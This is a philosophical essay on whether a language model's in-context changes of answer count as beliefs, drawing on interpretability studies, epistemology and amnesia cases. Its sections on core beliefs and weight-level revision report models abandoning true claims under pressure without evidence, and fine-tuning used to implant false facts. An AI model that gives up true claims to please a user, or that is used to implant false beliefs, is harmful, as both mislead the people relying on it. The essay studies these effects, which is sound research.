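Opposite day resembles the man biting his tongue, because the model gives false answers while some direction in its activations can still separate true from false. The researchers chose the new direction because it does this, so its stability on opposite day isn't an independent finding. But a direction that stays stable under one way of reversing the model's behaviour can be used to test others. If the role-play conversations had only masked the true answers, we might expect the direction to keep marking them as true. It didn't, which is some evidence that the conversations changed more than the model's answers.

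The meaning of the direction may have changed, rather than the status of the answers. A separate experiment by Lampinen and colleagues gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. They altered the activations just before the model answered, along a direction that normally made it more likely to say yes. After the chakras conversation, the same change made it more likely to say no, though the effect did not reverse in the consciousness conversation. However, a complete change in how the model represents truth should have affected the general questions too, and their margin hardly moved.

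Two other experiments show that the changes can be quickly undone. In a scripted debate between two copies of a model over whether they are conscious, the direction flipped back and forth as the model took each side. When the researchers added an exchange to the chakras conversation in which the model criticised its earlier answers, the margin moved a long way back towards the true answers, though it stayed below zero. The weights evidently retain what the model needs to represent the original answers, so even a complete reversal in the activations is not evidence that the model has lost the information.

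The form of the text mattered as well as its subject. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the margin, and one about a conscious language model changed it more, but still much less than the conversations did. Smaller models also seemed to change less. A Gemma model with 12 billion weights showed somewhat weaker reversals than the largest model, and one with 4 billion showed little change, perhaps because it was worse at using long conversations. Qwen3 14B also reversed its representations on opposite day, but it got only 52.2 per cent of the consciousness questions right to begin with, so the researchers couldn't test whether a conversation changed how it represented them.

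Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few conversations and a narrow range of concepts, and that asking a question may have altered the representations. They recorded the activations after supplying an answer, so they couldn't establish that these representations cause the model's answers. They also don't know how the reversals come about, but they favour role-play as an explanation for them over a change in what the model knows or believes.

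For the director case, the main limitation of the experiments is that neither conversation gave the model good evidence. A model's claim to be a god is not evidence that it is one, but an official notice is good evidence that B is the director. The experiments show that context can change more than the final choice of words, but they don't show that a notice does. Researchers could run the same test with a notice, checking whether the direction still marks "A is the director" as true when the model answers "B".

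### Whether the old answer can still be decoded

Other researchers study knowledge conflicts, in which the context contradicts what a model learned in training. Many of their methods record which answer the model gives. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), for example, puts a false statement before each question, much as Fouilhé and colleagues did, and labels the answer by whether it comes from training, from the prompt or from neither. The model always produces its most probable next token, so the label doesn't show how probable the other answers were. It would be the same if "B" had a probability of 0.51 and "A" 0.49 as if "B" had 0.95 and "A" 0.05.

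*Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) examines the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of a model reads and adds to. Between the 20th and 30th layers, the distribution of these numbers was significantly more skewed when the model answered from the supplied text than when it answered from training. This skew can indicate which source the model is using, but not whether the rejected answer is still there, because two models could show the same skew while only one retained "A".

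A classifier meant to decode the old answer from the model's activations might only detect a name that appears in the text. In the director case, the model's earlier answer and the notice both mention A. Researchers could avoid this problem by starting a new conversation with a notice that announces B's appointment without mentioning A. They could then compare the model with one trained on the same text minus the passages about A.

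Even then, finding "A" wouldn't be enough to show masking. The member of staff still remembers A after she has changed her mind, because she now believes that A used to be the director. She may even call A's extension out of habit when she is tired. Evidence for masking would show that the model still represents A as the current director, and that this representation still influences what it does.

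To distinguish masking from removal, it would help to leave the notice in place and look at both the activations and the rest of the model's behaviour. The evidence would favour masking if the model marked "A is the director" as true in most layers and overrode it only near the end, or if it answered "B" when asked but kept planning meetings around A's diary. It would favour removal, for as long as the notice was there, if the model marked the statement as false from the first layers that could represent such facts and its plans changed to fit B. Blocking the model's access to the notice wouldn't distinguish the two, because it has much the same effect as deleting the text and would probably bring "A" back in either case.

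## How far a revision in context reaches

If the model has revised its belief about who runs the institute from A to B, the change should also appear when the user doesn't ask for the director's name. It should affect whose signature the model puts on a contract, whom it invites to a dinner for heads of institutes, and what it assumes about A. Answering "B" to the same question a hundred times would not show that the revision extends to these other tasks.

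### Beliefs and states cut off from inference

In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) used the term "subdoxastic" for states that help to produce beliefs but aren't beliefs themselves. For example, a speaker can usually tell at once whether a sentence is grammatical, perhaps by drawing on stored rules, but can't say what the rules are. According to Stich, beliefs differ from these states in two ways. People can normally report what they believe, and beliefs are "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can combine with others to support almost any further belief.

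Suppose someone comes to believe that if a grammatical rule r holds, the linguist Noam Chomsky is mistaken. If she also believes r, as a linguist might, she will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. But she won't draw this conclusion if r is only stored in her language system, even though the rule shapes how she speaks.

A person can also get into a subdoxastic state in fewer ways than she can come to hold a belief. The visual system registers tiny differences between the images in the two eyes and uses them to judge depth. A person could come to believe that such a difference exists by reading an instrument or listening to an expert, but neither would put her visual system into the state that registers it.

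Beliefs and subdoxastic states differ in degree, since people miss many inferences from their beliefs and subdoxastic states may take part in a few. Stich accepted that the processes behind perception may be genuine inference, but denied that this makes the states involved beliefs. So a model whose answers to one question followed Bayes' rule perfectly might still have no belief about the director if the result had no effect on anything else.

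A test following Stich's idea would combine the notice with an arbitrary new premise. The user might write that the annual conference will be in Lyon if B is the director and in Oslo otherwise, and then ask for hotels. No training text could have linked B with Lyon in this way, so a model that looks for hotels in Lyon must have combined the notice with the new premise. Likewise, a model that puts B's name on a contract because directors usually sign contracts has combined the notice with something it learned in training.

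Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give a more detailed list of requirements. They look for representations inside a model that mark claims as true or false, and propose four conditions for calling such a representation belief-like:

- accuracy: it is mostly right on matters where the model should have true beliefs
- coherence: it respects logic and doesn't change when a claim is reworded
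- uniformity: it works in the same way for different subjects
- use: the model draws on it in producing its output

All four come in degrees. Coherence is harder to achieve than it sounds. In earlier work, the same researchers tested classifiers that seemed to read a model's beliefs from its activations with over 80 per cent accuracy. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell to between 40 and 60 per cent.

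A researcher can test whether a model uses a representation by altering it and seeing what else changes. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If the model recommends a newspaper instead after a researcher makes "umbrellas help keep people dry" register as false, it was probably using the representation. In the director case, a researcher could do the same with "B is the director" and see whether the letter, the contract and the guest list all change.

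None of the four conditions requires a belief to last. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model may update its beliefs temporarily in context, but they leave open how its beliefs at different times should be related.

Testing most of this doesn't require looking inside the model. In this example, the user has also said that only the director may sign contracts. The following requests would distinguish a model that treats B as the director from one that has only changed its answer to the original question.

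| Request | A model that treats B as the director | A model with only a new reply |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a contract for the institute | Puts B's name under the signature line | Puts A's name there |
| Invite the heads of local institutes to dinner | Includes B | Includes A |
| What post does B hold? | Director | Doesn't know |
| Who was the director before the notice? | A | B |
| What does A do now? | No longer directs the institute, but the notice gives no new post | Directs the institute |

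The last two rows test whether the model revises too much. A model that replaced A's name with B's everywhere would pass the first two tests but get the history wrong. Concluding that A has retired would also go too far, because the notice doesn't support it.

Coherence also limits the probabilities. Suppose the model gives 0.95 to the claim that B is the director and 0.9 to the claim that the director will sign a particular contract. The probability that both are true is at least 0.95 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.85, so the model should give at least 0.85 to the claim that B will sign. If it gave 0.3, the notice would have changed its answer about the director without changing its answer about the contract as much as coherence requires.

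The wording of these requests matters, as another of Stich's examples shows. In an experiment by E. H. Hess, men found a photograph more attractive when the pupils had been enlarged, but couldn't say what the difference was. Some might have noticed it if asked about the pupils, but Stich thought such a question would produce a new belief rather than bring out an old one. Asking a model "Who is the director, and who should therefore sign?" could likewise prompt an inference it wouldn't otherwise have made, so asking only for a draft contract is a better test.

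### When words and actions change by different amounts

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, compared changes in models' stated positions with changes in their actions. They first asked a model for its position on an issue and gave it a task in which its actions could imply a position. For example, choosing a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism. The model then took part in a debate, faced a persuasive opponent, read a long text or did research on the web. With this in its context window, it answered the question and did the task again. A second model judged which position each action implied.

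The debates and attempts at persuasion covered 30 moral dilemmas and 30 questions about safety. The reading and research tests used 51 political questions, and the reading material ran to as many as 80,000 words. For the four models that took every test, the percentages of positions and actions that changed after debate and reading were:

| Model | Positions, debate | Actions, debate | Positions, reading | Actions, reading |
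|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |

Context affects both a model's stated positions and its actions, but unevenly. When an opponent tried to persuade GPT-5, 72.7 per cent of its stated positions changed, but only 43.3 per cent of its actions did. In longer tests of persuasion, stated positions tended to change in the first few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation grew.

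These totals don't show how often a model changed both its position and its action on the same issue. GPT-5's figures for debate, 54.7 and 40.6 per cent, add up to less than 100, so both changes could have occurred together in as many as 40.6 per cent of cases or in none. Geng and colleagues report that changes in stated positions often carried over into actions, but that the two were only partly aligned.

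They also found that the changes didn't depend much on the passages most relevant to a question. After reading three conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its position in 90 per cent of cases. When the researchers blanked out up to 200 of the sentences closest in meaning to each question, the figure stayed between 83 and 90 per cent. In the director case, this would be like switching to "B" after reading a thick file on the institute with the notice removed. Moral and political positions differ from facts about appointments, and a text's general outlook may reasonably affect them. But even when a change extends from what a model says to what it does, it isn't necessarily a response to evidence.

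If the model told the user that B was the director and then addressed a letter to A, it would resemble the people Schwitzgebel discusses in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*. They sincerely assert one thing, for example that all races are intellectually equal, but are disposed to act as if it were false. He also counts them as in-between cases. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* objects to treating what such people say as their real belief on the grounds that people can reason with what they can put into words. It argues that verbal states are less sophisticated than this view assumes, that non-verbal states are more sophisticated, and that both meet Stich's test imperfectly. If that is right, the model's statement about B does not automatically take priority over its letter to A in deciding what it believes.

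### One degree of belief behind many answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked whether a single number could account for a model's answers to many different requests. They used 500 cases of each of three kinds: patients who might have kidney disease, games of Werewolf in which one player is secretly the werewolf, and social science experiments with results to predict. Each case came with 16 requests, some for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

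The number, z, represents the model's degree of belief, for example that the patient has the disease. For a decision between two actions, their formula is

logit P(action given z) = α + β logit(z)

where logit(x) is the logarithm of x/(1 − x), and α and β are fitted to each kind of decision. They required β to be positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes the action more likely. They estimated z from some of the model's answers to a case and used it to predict the others.

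Some of the requests put the same choice in different terms. One was to act if the probability was above 20 per cent. Another was a bet that would win four points if the event occurred and lose one if it didn't. In a third, a missed case was four times as bad as a false alarm. In all three, an agent who maximises expected value should act when the probability is above 1/(4 + 1), or 0.2.

For the most capable models, z correctly predicted which of two cases would get the higher answer about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The predictions also held up for ways of framing a decision and kinds of case that the researchers had left out when fitting the formula. For the best models, the answer to one direct question about the probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers together. Weaker models were less consistent, and often acted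 only at a higher probability when the choice was presented as a bet.

The prompt supplied the details of each patient, game or experiment. Training gave the model general knowledge about kidney disease, but its degree of belief about this patient depended on text that a reset would erase. So a state that exists only in one conversation can guide many different answers. However, all 16 requests concerned the same yes-or-no question, a narrower range than Stich had in mind. The cases also didn't require a model to give up a trained answer, as the notice does.

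In another experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. An answer also generally predicted other answers given after the same piece of reasoning better than it predicted answers given after a different piece. The model's own text had changed a whole group of answers together without adding any facts about the patient or the game, so a broad change in a model's answers can have a cause other than evidence.

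### Giving way without evidence

Pressure from a user is another such cause. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to talk 16 models out of five well-established claims, including that the Earth is round, that Madrid is the capital of Spain and that 2 + 2 = 4. They appealed to friendship and trust, raised general doubts about whether a model can know anything, and used the model's concessions against it. They offered no evidence against the claims.

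The researchers got every model to give up claims it had at first firmly defended. Eight models available in October 2025 usually did so within three to eight turns. Some of the eight available in February 2026, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted appeals to trust but gave way to sceptical arguments. The researchers counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or suspended judgement in at least one of five conversations, so the study doesn't show how often the models gave way.

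An appeal to friendship is just as likely if the Earth is flat as if it is round, so the likelihood ratio is one and the model's confidence should not change. A good argument for doubting training data in general might justify less confidence in everything the model learned from it. A model that responds by suspending judgement may have overestimated the argument, but the argument gives no support at all to a model that endorses the claim that the Earth is flat.

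It would be too quick to conclude that models respond only to text and not to evidence. All of a model's evidence in the director case is text, so the question is whether evidence has an effect that pressure doesn't. This is harder to test with the director than with the shape of the Earth, because a user who says that B is in charge may well know. Her word is some evidence, though weaker than an official notice. Let t be a conversation in which she says it once, and t⁺ the same conversation with added appeals to trust. A model that responds only to evidence should meet two conditions:

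- P_W("A" given n and q) is well below P_W("A" given t and q)
- P_W("A" given t⁺ and q) is close to P_W("A" given t and q)

A model that meets the first condition but not the second responds to both evidence and pressure, as many people do. The member of staff might change her mind on Monday because of the notice, then give in to an insistent colleague about something else on Tuesday. Giving in on Tuesday wouldn't show that she hadn't revised a belief on Monday. Sokol and colleagues didn't test people in the same conversations, so they can't say whether people would hold out longer.

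They conclude more narrowly that the five claims didn't function as core beliefs under these conditions. They call a belief core when many other beliefs depend on it, so a person will usually keep it even when she can't answer an argument against it. They contrast this with an ordinary belief, such as that a friend lives in Germany, which people readily update when they hear that the friend has moved. The belief that A is the director is ordinary in this sense, so it isn't a sign of weakness that the model drops it after reading a notice, although it might be if the model dropped its beliefs about arithmetic as easily.

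The models may also have been pretending to believe the false claim. The researchers told them not to treat it as a hypothesis and excluded answers that openly did so, but acknowledge that a model could pretend without saying so. After agreeing that the Earth was flat, GPT-4o described how horizons, ships and the sun would look on a flat Earth. Drawing out consequences like this is typical of belief, but novelists also do it for claims they don't believe.

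A practical task on another subject would be more informative. If the model then planned a long flight using distances on a globe, its earlier agreement would look like a concession to the user. In the director case, a model that answered "B" only because the user insisted might still put A's name on the contract.

### Revision through the weights

Changes made by training often seem to reach less far than those made by a pasted notice, though a defender of weight-level beliefs might expect the opposite. Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on a fact in one direction often can't use it in the other. For example, a model that has learned who someone's mother is may be unable to name the mother's son. Researchers call this the reversal curse. According to *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), it affected models of many sizes, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Training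 on other facts in both directions didn't help with facts that appeared in only one.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave the model Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either in its context window or by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of texts. In Berglund's test, the model had to pick the name that matched a description of an invented celebrity. With the texts in its context window, it was almost always right. After ordinary fine-tuning, it was almost always wrong, because it tended to pick names that had come after descriptions in training, whatever the question.

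The gap between context and fine-tuning was smaller in other tests. In one, the texts stated comparisons between nonsense creatures, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the questions reversed them. Context still did better, and its advantage was larger when the model had to combine two statements in a syllogism. The most elaborate test described 110 categories of animals and objects under invented names, in 2,200 short documents. Context was moderately better overall, but it helped very little with the hardest questions, which were about categories that the texts described only by naming their parent category. Fine-tuning also led to some correct reversals in this test, perhaps because related facts in the other documents supported them.

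Fine-tuning improved greatly when the researchers had a model read the original training texts in context and write rephrasings, reversals and other inferences, which they added to the training set. The fine-tuned model then often did as well as the model with the texts in its context window, and in many cases better. For the notice, the extra texts might include "B holds the post of director" and "B now signs the institute's contracts". A revision made in the weights therefore need not be narrow, but here its wider reach came from inferences that a model had first made in context.

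These were new facts about invented things, so they didn't conflict with any trained answer. Attempts to implant false facts that conflict with what a model has learned are a closer match to replacing "A". One method is to generate many documents that treat a false claim as true and fine-tune the model on them. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that the most important factors were stating the claim clearly and keeping the documents consistent with one another. The apparent credibility of their sources made little difference, although replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests.

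The complaint that a model responds to text rather than evidence applies to training as well as to context, which is awkward for the view that weight changes are the true responses to evidence. A careful reader trusts an official notice more than an anonymous post, but the source apparently matters little in this kind of training. Agreement between sources can be good evidence if they are independent, but these documents all came from the same generator.

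Beliefs changed through the weights seem to hold up better than beliefs changed through context when a user argues back. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model to accept whatever facts its prompt lists, using 200 to 500 generated documents for each fact in the training set. The trained model took on listed facts better than the original model did with an ordinary prompt. But it gave them up more easily during a conversation than models fine-tuned on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

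This may not count in favour of the weights, because the implanted facts were false and a user who argued against them was right. By Smith's test, a state that persists despite good evidence against it is behaving less like a belief. Resistance would be a merit only if the pressure offered no evidence.

### When reach and duration favour different states

Suppose the developer fine-tunes the model on the single sentence "The institute's director is B". In a new conversation, the model names B when asked for the director, but it can't say what post B holds, and it leaves A's name on the contract. The same model with its original weights and the notice in its context window gets all three right, but only until the conversation ends.

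The fine-tuned state lasts longer, but it is less connected to the rest of what the model can do than the state produced by the notice in context, so by Stich's test the fine-tuned answer looks subdoxastic. Anyone who counts only states stored in the weights as beliefs would have to say that the fine-tuned model believes B is the director and the model given the notice does not, even though the model given the notice can work out who signs, whom to invite and what the notice leaves open about A.

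The defender could reply that neither state is a full belief, because a full belief has both reach and duration. The model's original answer "A" may well have both if many training documents mentioned A in different ways. The staff member's belief may also have both, since they can name B to a caller next week and know whose signature to ask for. This view is reasonable, but it gives up the claim that changing the weights is enough to revise a belief. It also implies that a developer could permanently change the model's answer about the director without giving the model a new belief.

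The evidence doesn't establish a general rule that revisions in context reach further and revisions in the weights last longer. Lampinen and colleagues found that long contexts interfered with the model's answers, and when they tested their largest document sets in context, they used only an eighth of the documents at a time. The test of Cortex, which changed the weights, measured how well factual changes survived later ones, not how many months they would last. Training that includes a wide range of inferences can produce a revision that both reaches far and lasts.

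The comparison does rule out one reason for dismissing the answer "B". If the notice had changed only the model's reply to one question, it would have been fair to say that the reply didn't express the model's belief about the director. A model that passes the tests with the contract and the guest list has connected the notice with what it learned in training about how institutes work. A critic can still object that the connection ends with the conversation, but that objection is about how long the state lasts, not how it works during the conversation.

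## Whether a belief must outlast the conversation

A critic can accept that the answer "B" affects the contract and the guest list and still deny that it is a belief, because beliefs last and this answer is gone by the next morning.

But people who call beliefs stable may mean that a belief lasts, that it holds up against new evidence, or that it is the same in every setting at a given time. The reset bears directly only on how long the answer lasts. It provides no evidence against B, and it doesn't show that the model treats B as the director for some purposes and not for others while the notice is there. David Hume, Hannes Leitgeb and Michael Bratman link belief with different kinds of stability.

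### Hume's steady dispositions

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume defined a belief as "a lively idea related to a present impression". A belief that fits this definition could last only a moment. Loeb (2004), in *Stability and Justification in Hume's Treatise, Another Look*, defends a reading on which steadiness is essential to belief. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of his earlier book, *Stability and Justification in Hume's Treatise*, Loeb takes beliefs to be steady dispositions and lively ideas to be their manifestations. The reviewer notes that this seems to conflict with Hume's definition, but agrees that liveliness can't be what justifies a belief, since superstition and poetry also produce lively ideas.

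Kelly explains in *Stability and Partiality in Hume's Moral Philosophy* that stable beliefs, unlike "momentary" or "floating" ideas, steadily influence thought, feeling and action. They keep the mind from wandering and allow people to plan. *Integrating Hume's Accounts of Belief and Justification* likewise treats a steady influence on the will as the natural function of belief. This is the best support in Hume for requiring beliefs to last, because plans take time. For example, a model that loses the notice overnight can't keep planning next month's conference around B.

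The model can, however, plan the whole conference in one long conversation without changing its answer. After twenty messages about catering, it still chooses B to give the welcome speech. If it held only a floating idea, it might address one letter to B and the next to A, even with the notice in its context window the whole time.

On Loeb's reading of Hume, beliefs are usually unsettled by a conflict. Hume describes someone hanging over a precipice in an iron cage, who has good evidence of being safe but feels afraid when looking down. Loeb explains the fear as a clash between a generalisation about heights and a better one about well-fastened chains, while the reviewer thinks the fear itself disturbs the belief. Either way, something present works against the belief, whereas nothing in the model's new conversation works against "B". Loeb also cites Hume's remark that conviction weakens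 as a memory gets older. So Hume didn't think a belief had to keep its full strength over time, although weakening over years is very different from disappearing all at once.

Loeb separates what makes a state a belief from what justifies it. On his reading, the philosophers' belief in material substance is unstable, and therefore unjustified, but they do believe in it. In reply to a critic, Frederick Schmitt, he distinguishes three ways to measure the stability that justifies:

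- peak stability: the belief has to hold up at the highest level of reflection the account considers
- average stability: whatever produced the belief has to give stable results across the person's beliefs as a whole
- temporal stability: it has to give stable results during the period to which the belief belongs

Loeb had in mind the more and less reflective periods of a person's life. If a conversation counts as a period, "B" could be stable on the temporal measure but might do badly on the average measure. But both measures are standards for justified belief, so failing them wouldn't show that the model had no belief.

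### High probability that stays high

Leitgeb, in *The Humean Thesis on Belief*, proposes that to believe something is to have a degree of belief in it that is not only high but stably high. Pettigrew (2014), in *Comments on the Humean thesis on belief*, gives the condition as

Bel(X) if and only if P(X given Y) > r, for every Y with Poss(Y) and P(Y) > 0

Bel(X) means that the person believes X, and r is a threshold such as 0.5. Poss(Y) means that her beliefs don't rule out Y. *A Joint Theory of Belief and Probability* describes a closely related condition as having a high probability "under salient suppositions".

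The earlier figures for the director show what this requires. Before the notice arrives, there are four possibilities:

- A is the director and no notice names B: 0.9481
- A is the director but a false notice names B: 0.0019
- B is the director and a notice says so: 0.0361
- B is the director but no notice says so: 0.0139

A reasoner with these probabilities who regards the notice as possible doesn't believe that A is the director, because the notice would lower the probability of A to 0.05. But she could instead believe both that A is the director and that no notice will name B, which together have a probability of 0.9481. She has then ruled out the notice, and none of the remaining possibilities lowers the probability of A below about 0.95. The notice would still end her belief about A if it arrived. Leitgeb's condition is therefore compatible with Smith's, because it requires a belief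 to withstand only the evidence that the believer has not ruled out.

All the probabilities in the condition belong to one person at one time, so it doesn't require her to have the same probabilities the next day. The reset isn't one of the possibilities Y, because the model doesn't learn anything from it. A user could tell the model about the reset by writing "This conversation will be deleted tonight", but that sentence gives no reason to doubt the notice, so the model should still answer "B".

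The condition does matter within the conversation. Suppose a single report against B would lower the probability that B is the director from 0.95 to 0.4 in a conversation with the full notice, but only to 0.9 in one with a summary. If such a report is possible and r is 0.5, the model believes that B is the director only in the second conversation. It is hard to decide which reports count as possible for a language model. Researchers can add any text and measure the new probability, but this doesn't show what the model had ruled out.

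A belief's persistence through unrelated text, such as twenty messages about catering, is a poor guide to how well it will withstand evidence. Li and colleagues showed models a record of sixteen coin tosses and used activation steering to shift their answers, as if the record had contained more heads or more tails. They then added either sixteen new tosses or a passage of the same length about a town library. In two models with 8 billion weights, the effect of steering was at least as strong after the library passage as before it. After the new tosses, no more than 12 per cent of the effect remained in one model and 24 per cent in the other, compared with 42 and 43 per cent for the effect of a real record, so the steered answers gave way too easily to evidence. In a third model, Qwen3.8-27B, the effect of steering held up against new tosses slightly better than the effect of a real record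 did.

Leitgeb's theory also makes belief depend on how we divide up the possibilities. In a fair lottery with a hundred tickets, the probability that ticket 7 will lose is 0.99. If a person considers only whether ticket 7 wins or loses, she can believe that it will lose. If she treats a win for each ticket as a separate possibility and rules none of them out, she has to consider the supposition that either ticket 7 or ticket 8 won. On that supposition, the probability that ticket 7 lost is only 0.5, which isn't above the threshold, so she can't believe that it will lose. The theory therefore gives little support to the view that beliefs should stay the same whatever the topic of conversation.

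Staffel (2015) rejects this account in *Beliefs, buses and lotteries*, arguing that rational belief can't be stably high credence (degree of belief). In *Pluralism about belief states*, Pettigrew questions Leitgeb's assumption that a single kind of state plays all the roles of belief, which include guiding decisions and assertions. He suggests that there may be several kinds, each playing some of the roles. In the director case, "B" guides decisions and assertions for one conversation, and "A" is available at the start of every conversation. A pluralist could count both as belief-like states without choosing one as the real belief, but would have to specify which kind had changed when saying that the model had changed its mind.

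### The same belief for every purpose

In "Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context" (1992), Michael Bratman argues that a reasonable person doesn't believe something relative to one practical context while not believing it relative to another. Acceptance, which means taking something for granted in deciding what to do, can vary in this way. Someone planning a building project may be unsure of the cost. Because running out of money halfway would be very bad, he takes for granted that the cost will be at the top of the estimated range. If a friend offers him a bet on the actual cost, he reasons from a different figure, though his beliefs about the cost are the same.

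This seems to count against the answer "B", because the model can give it to one user while telling another that A is the director. But Bratman's contexts differ in what a person is doing and what is at stake, not in what evidence they have. These two conversations differ in evidence, because only the first user's contains the notice. Someone might object that a single agent is having both conversations and should combine its evidence, but that is a dispute about what the agent is.

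A fairer test would leave the notice in place and change the purpose of the question. The user could ask the model who the director is out of curiosity, then ask whose name to put on an expensive contract, then offer it a bet. The model may become more careful as the stakes rise, for example by advising the user to phone the institute before sending the contract. That would be a change in what it is willing to do on a given probability. If the probability stayed near 0.95, the answer would be independent of context in Bratman's sense.

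Smolin and Wilder came closest to this test when they turned the same choice into a bet. The most capable models' answers still largely fit a single degree of belief. Weaker models' answers were less consistent and could be acceptances that varied with the task.

### Beliefs that people soon lose

Many ordinary beliefs last only seconds. A driver looks in the mirror and believes that a van is close behind, then looks again and drops the belief because she sees that the van has turned off. A pedestrian who reads the number plate of a passing car and forgets it by the next corner is a closer parallel to the reset, because no new evidence ends her belief. If someone had asked her at once, she would have given the number, and a second look could have corrected her. We say that she has forgotten the number, which implies that she briefly knew it.

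A critic might reply that the pedestrian only saw the number and never formed a belief about it. That objection is harder to make about Henry Molaison, who, after brain surgery for epilepsy in 1953, could form almost no lasting memories of events. The psychologist Brenda Milner reported that he was extremely upset when he heard that a favourite uncle had died. He then forgot, and would later ask when his uncle was coming to visit. Each time he heard the news again, he was as distressed as before.

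We would naturally say that Molaison believed his uncle was dead, then lost that belief and again believed he was alive. This resembles the director case, because news replaced old information, which then returned without any new evidence. If a belief had to outlast the occasion on which someone acquired it, Molaison would have grieved for his uncle without ever believing that his uncle had died.

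Clive Wearing, a musician whose memory lasted for less than a minute after a brain infection in 1985, kept a diary in which he repeatedly wrote that he was awake for the first time. He crossed out earlier entries that claimed the same thing, so his conviction guided what he did, even though he would soon forget it and form it again. He also held it despite good evidence against it in his own handwriting, so it would do worse on Smith's test than the model's answer "B".

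The comparison between amnesia and a chatbot fails in several ways:

- Molaison lost new information when his attention moved to something else. Milner described how he held on to the number 584 for about fifteen minutes by constantly working it out from a scheme he had invented, and lost it soon after he stopped. The model doesn't have to rehearse the notice, and loses it only when the text goes.
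- The model returns exactly to its earlier state, but Molaison didn't. With practice, he got better at drawing a shape while looking at it in a mirror, though he didn't remember having practised, and he eventually learned the layout of a house he had moved into after his operation.
- A user can restore the model's answer by reopening the old conversation. Nobody could restore Molaison's memory of hearing about his uncle.

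These differences don't show that a belief has to last. They would matter if they left the model with nothing like a belief during the conversation, but while the notice is in its context, the model has better access to it than Molaison had to his number. Molaison also had many lasting beliefs, such as those about his childhood, and someone could argue that his brief beliefs counted only because of these. But the model also has many answers that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

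The cases remove one objection to calling the model's answer "B" a belief, but they can't show that it is one. We have good reasons to think that Molaison had beliefs, including his distress and everything he had in common with other people. People dispute whether those reasons apply to a language model, so other objections could still succeed.

### What is left after a reset

In "Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe" (1994), Robert Audi distinguishes a belief that someone has without thinking about it from a readiness to form a belief. Most people have never considered whether a piano weighs more than a teaspoon. They would believe that it does as soon as someone asked, but on Audi's view they may have had only a disposition to believe it beforehand. By contrast, someone who knows her own address believes it even when she is thinking about something else.

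During the messages about catering, the model's information about B is like the address. After the reset, the model is only disposed to believe that B is the director, since it would answer "B" if someone pasted in the notice again. It had the same disposition before it first read the notice. So Audi's distinction gives no reason to say that the model still believes overnight that B is the director, but it is consistent with the model having believed this the day before.

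His distinction is also a problem for the view that the model's real beliefs are its weight-level dispositions. A model's weights can dispose it to give the right total for two numbers it has never seen together. If every such disposition were a belief, the model would believe the answers to a vast number of sums that nobody had ever asked it. Many of its weight-level dispositions are therefore better described as dispositions to believe. The answer "A" is more like a stored belief, because the training text stated it. The weights are responsible for both kinds of answer, but the model arrives at them differently.

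### Accepting, supposing and pretending

A different objection is that the model didn't believe B was the director even while the notice was in its context. On this view, it only treated the claim as true for the sake of the conversation, as a lawyer can treat her client as innocent while privately thinking otherwise. That would explain why the answer "B" disappeared so easily when the conversation ended.

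L. Jonathan Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992) describes belief as a disposition to feel that something is true when one considers it, and acceptance as a policy of using it as a premise, whether or not it feels true. If the model has no feelings, then on this account it believes neither "A" nor "B", and at most accepts both. Cohen's distinction might show that the model has no beliefs to revise, but not that it still believed "A".

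Bratman's account gives the objection more support, because acceptance can depend on what is useful while belief depends mainly on evidence. If the user had written "It would help me if you treated B as the director" and the model had done so, that would look like acceptance. In the director case, the change followed an official notice, which is evidence. However, a chatbot's developer may have included an instruction in the context window to rely on any documents the user supplies. The model might then be accepting whatever it reads, as a matter of policy. The user could test for this by pasting in an obviously unreliable document.

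In "On the Aim of Belief" (2000), David Velleman argues that believing something means regarding it as true with the aim of doing so only if it is true. People also regard things as true when they suppose or imagine them, but with other aims. Imagining can even lead to action, as when a child pretends to be an elephant and moves like one. If Velleman is right, the letters to B aren't enough to show that the model believed in B, because pretence could have produced the same letters.

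Schmitt raises a related objection to Loeb's reading of Hume, which is that explaining belief by its steadiness leaves out the aim of truth. Loeb replies that Hume thought animals had beliefs but could hardly have thought they checked those beliefs for accuracy. Velleman can avoid this difficulty because he allows the aim to belong to the systems that regulate a creature's beliefs, even if the creature never thinks about truth. A language model could meet that weaker requirement if its answers changed with the evidence rather than with convenience.

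The most direct way to test this is to replace the notice with a supposition. Let s be a conversation in which the user writes "Suppose B is the director", and let q* be the question "Who is really the director?" A model that separates supposing from learning should meet two conditions:

- P_W("A" given s and q*) is close to 0.95
- P_W("A" given n and q*) is close to 0.05

The difference should also appear when new evidence arrives. If the user then pastes in a notice naming C, a model working on the supposition can keep B at the head of the table in its seating plan, while a model that had believed the earlier notice should move C there.

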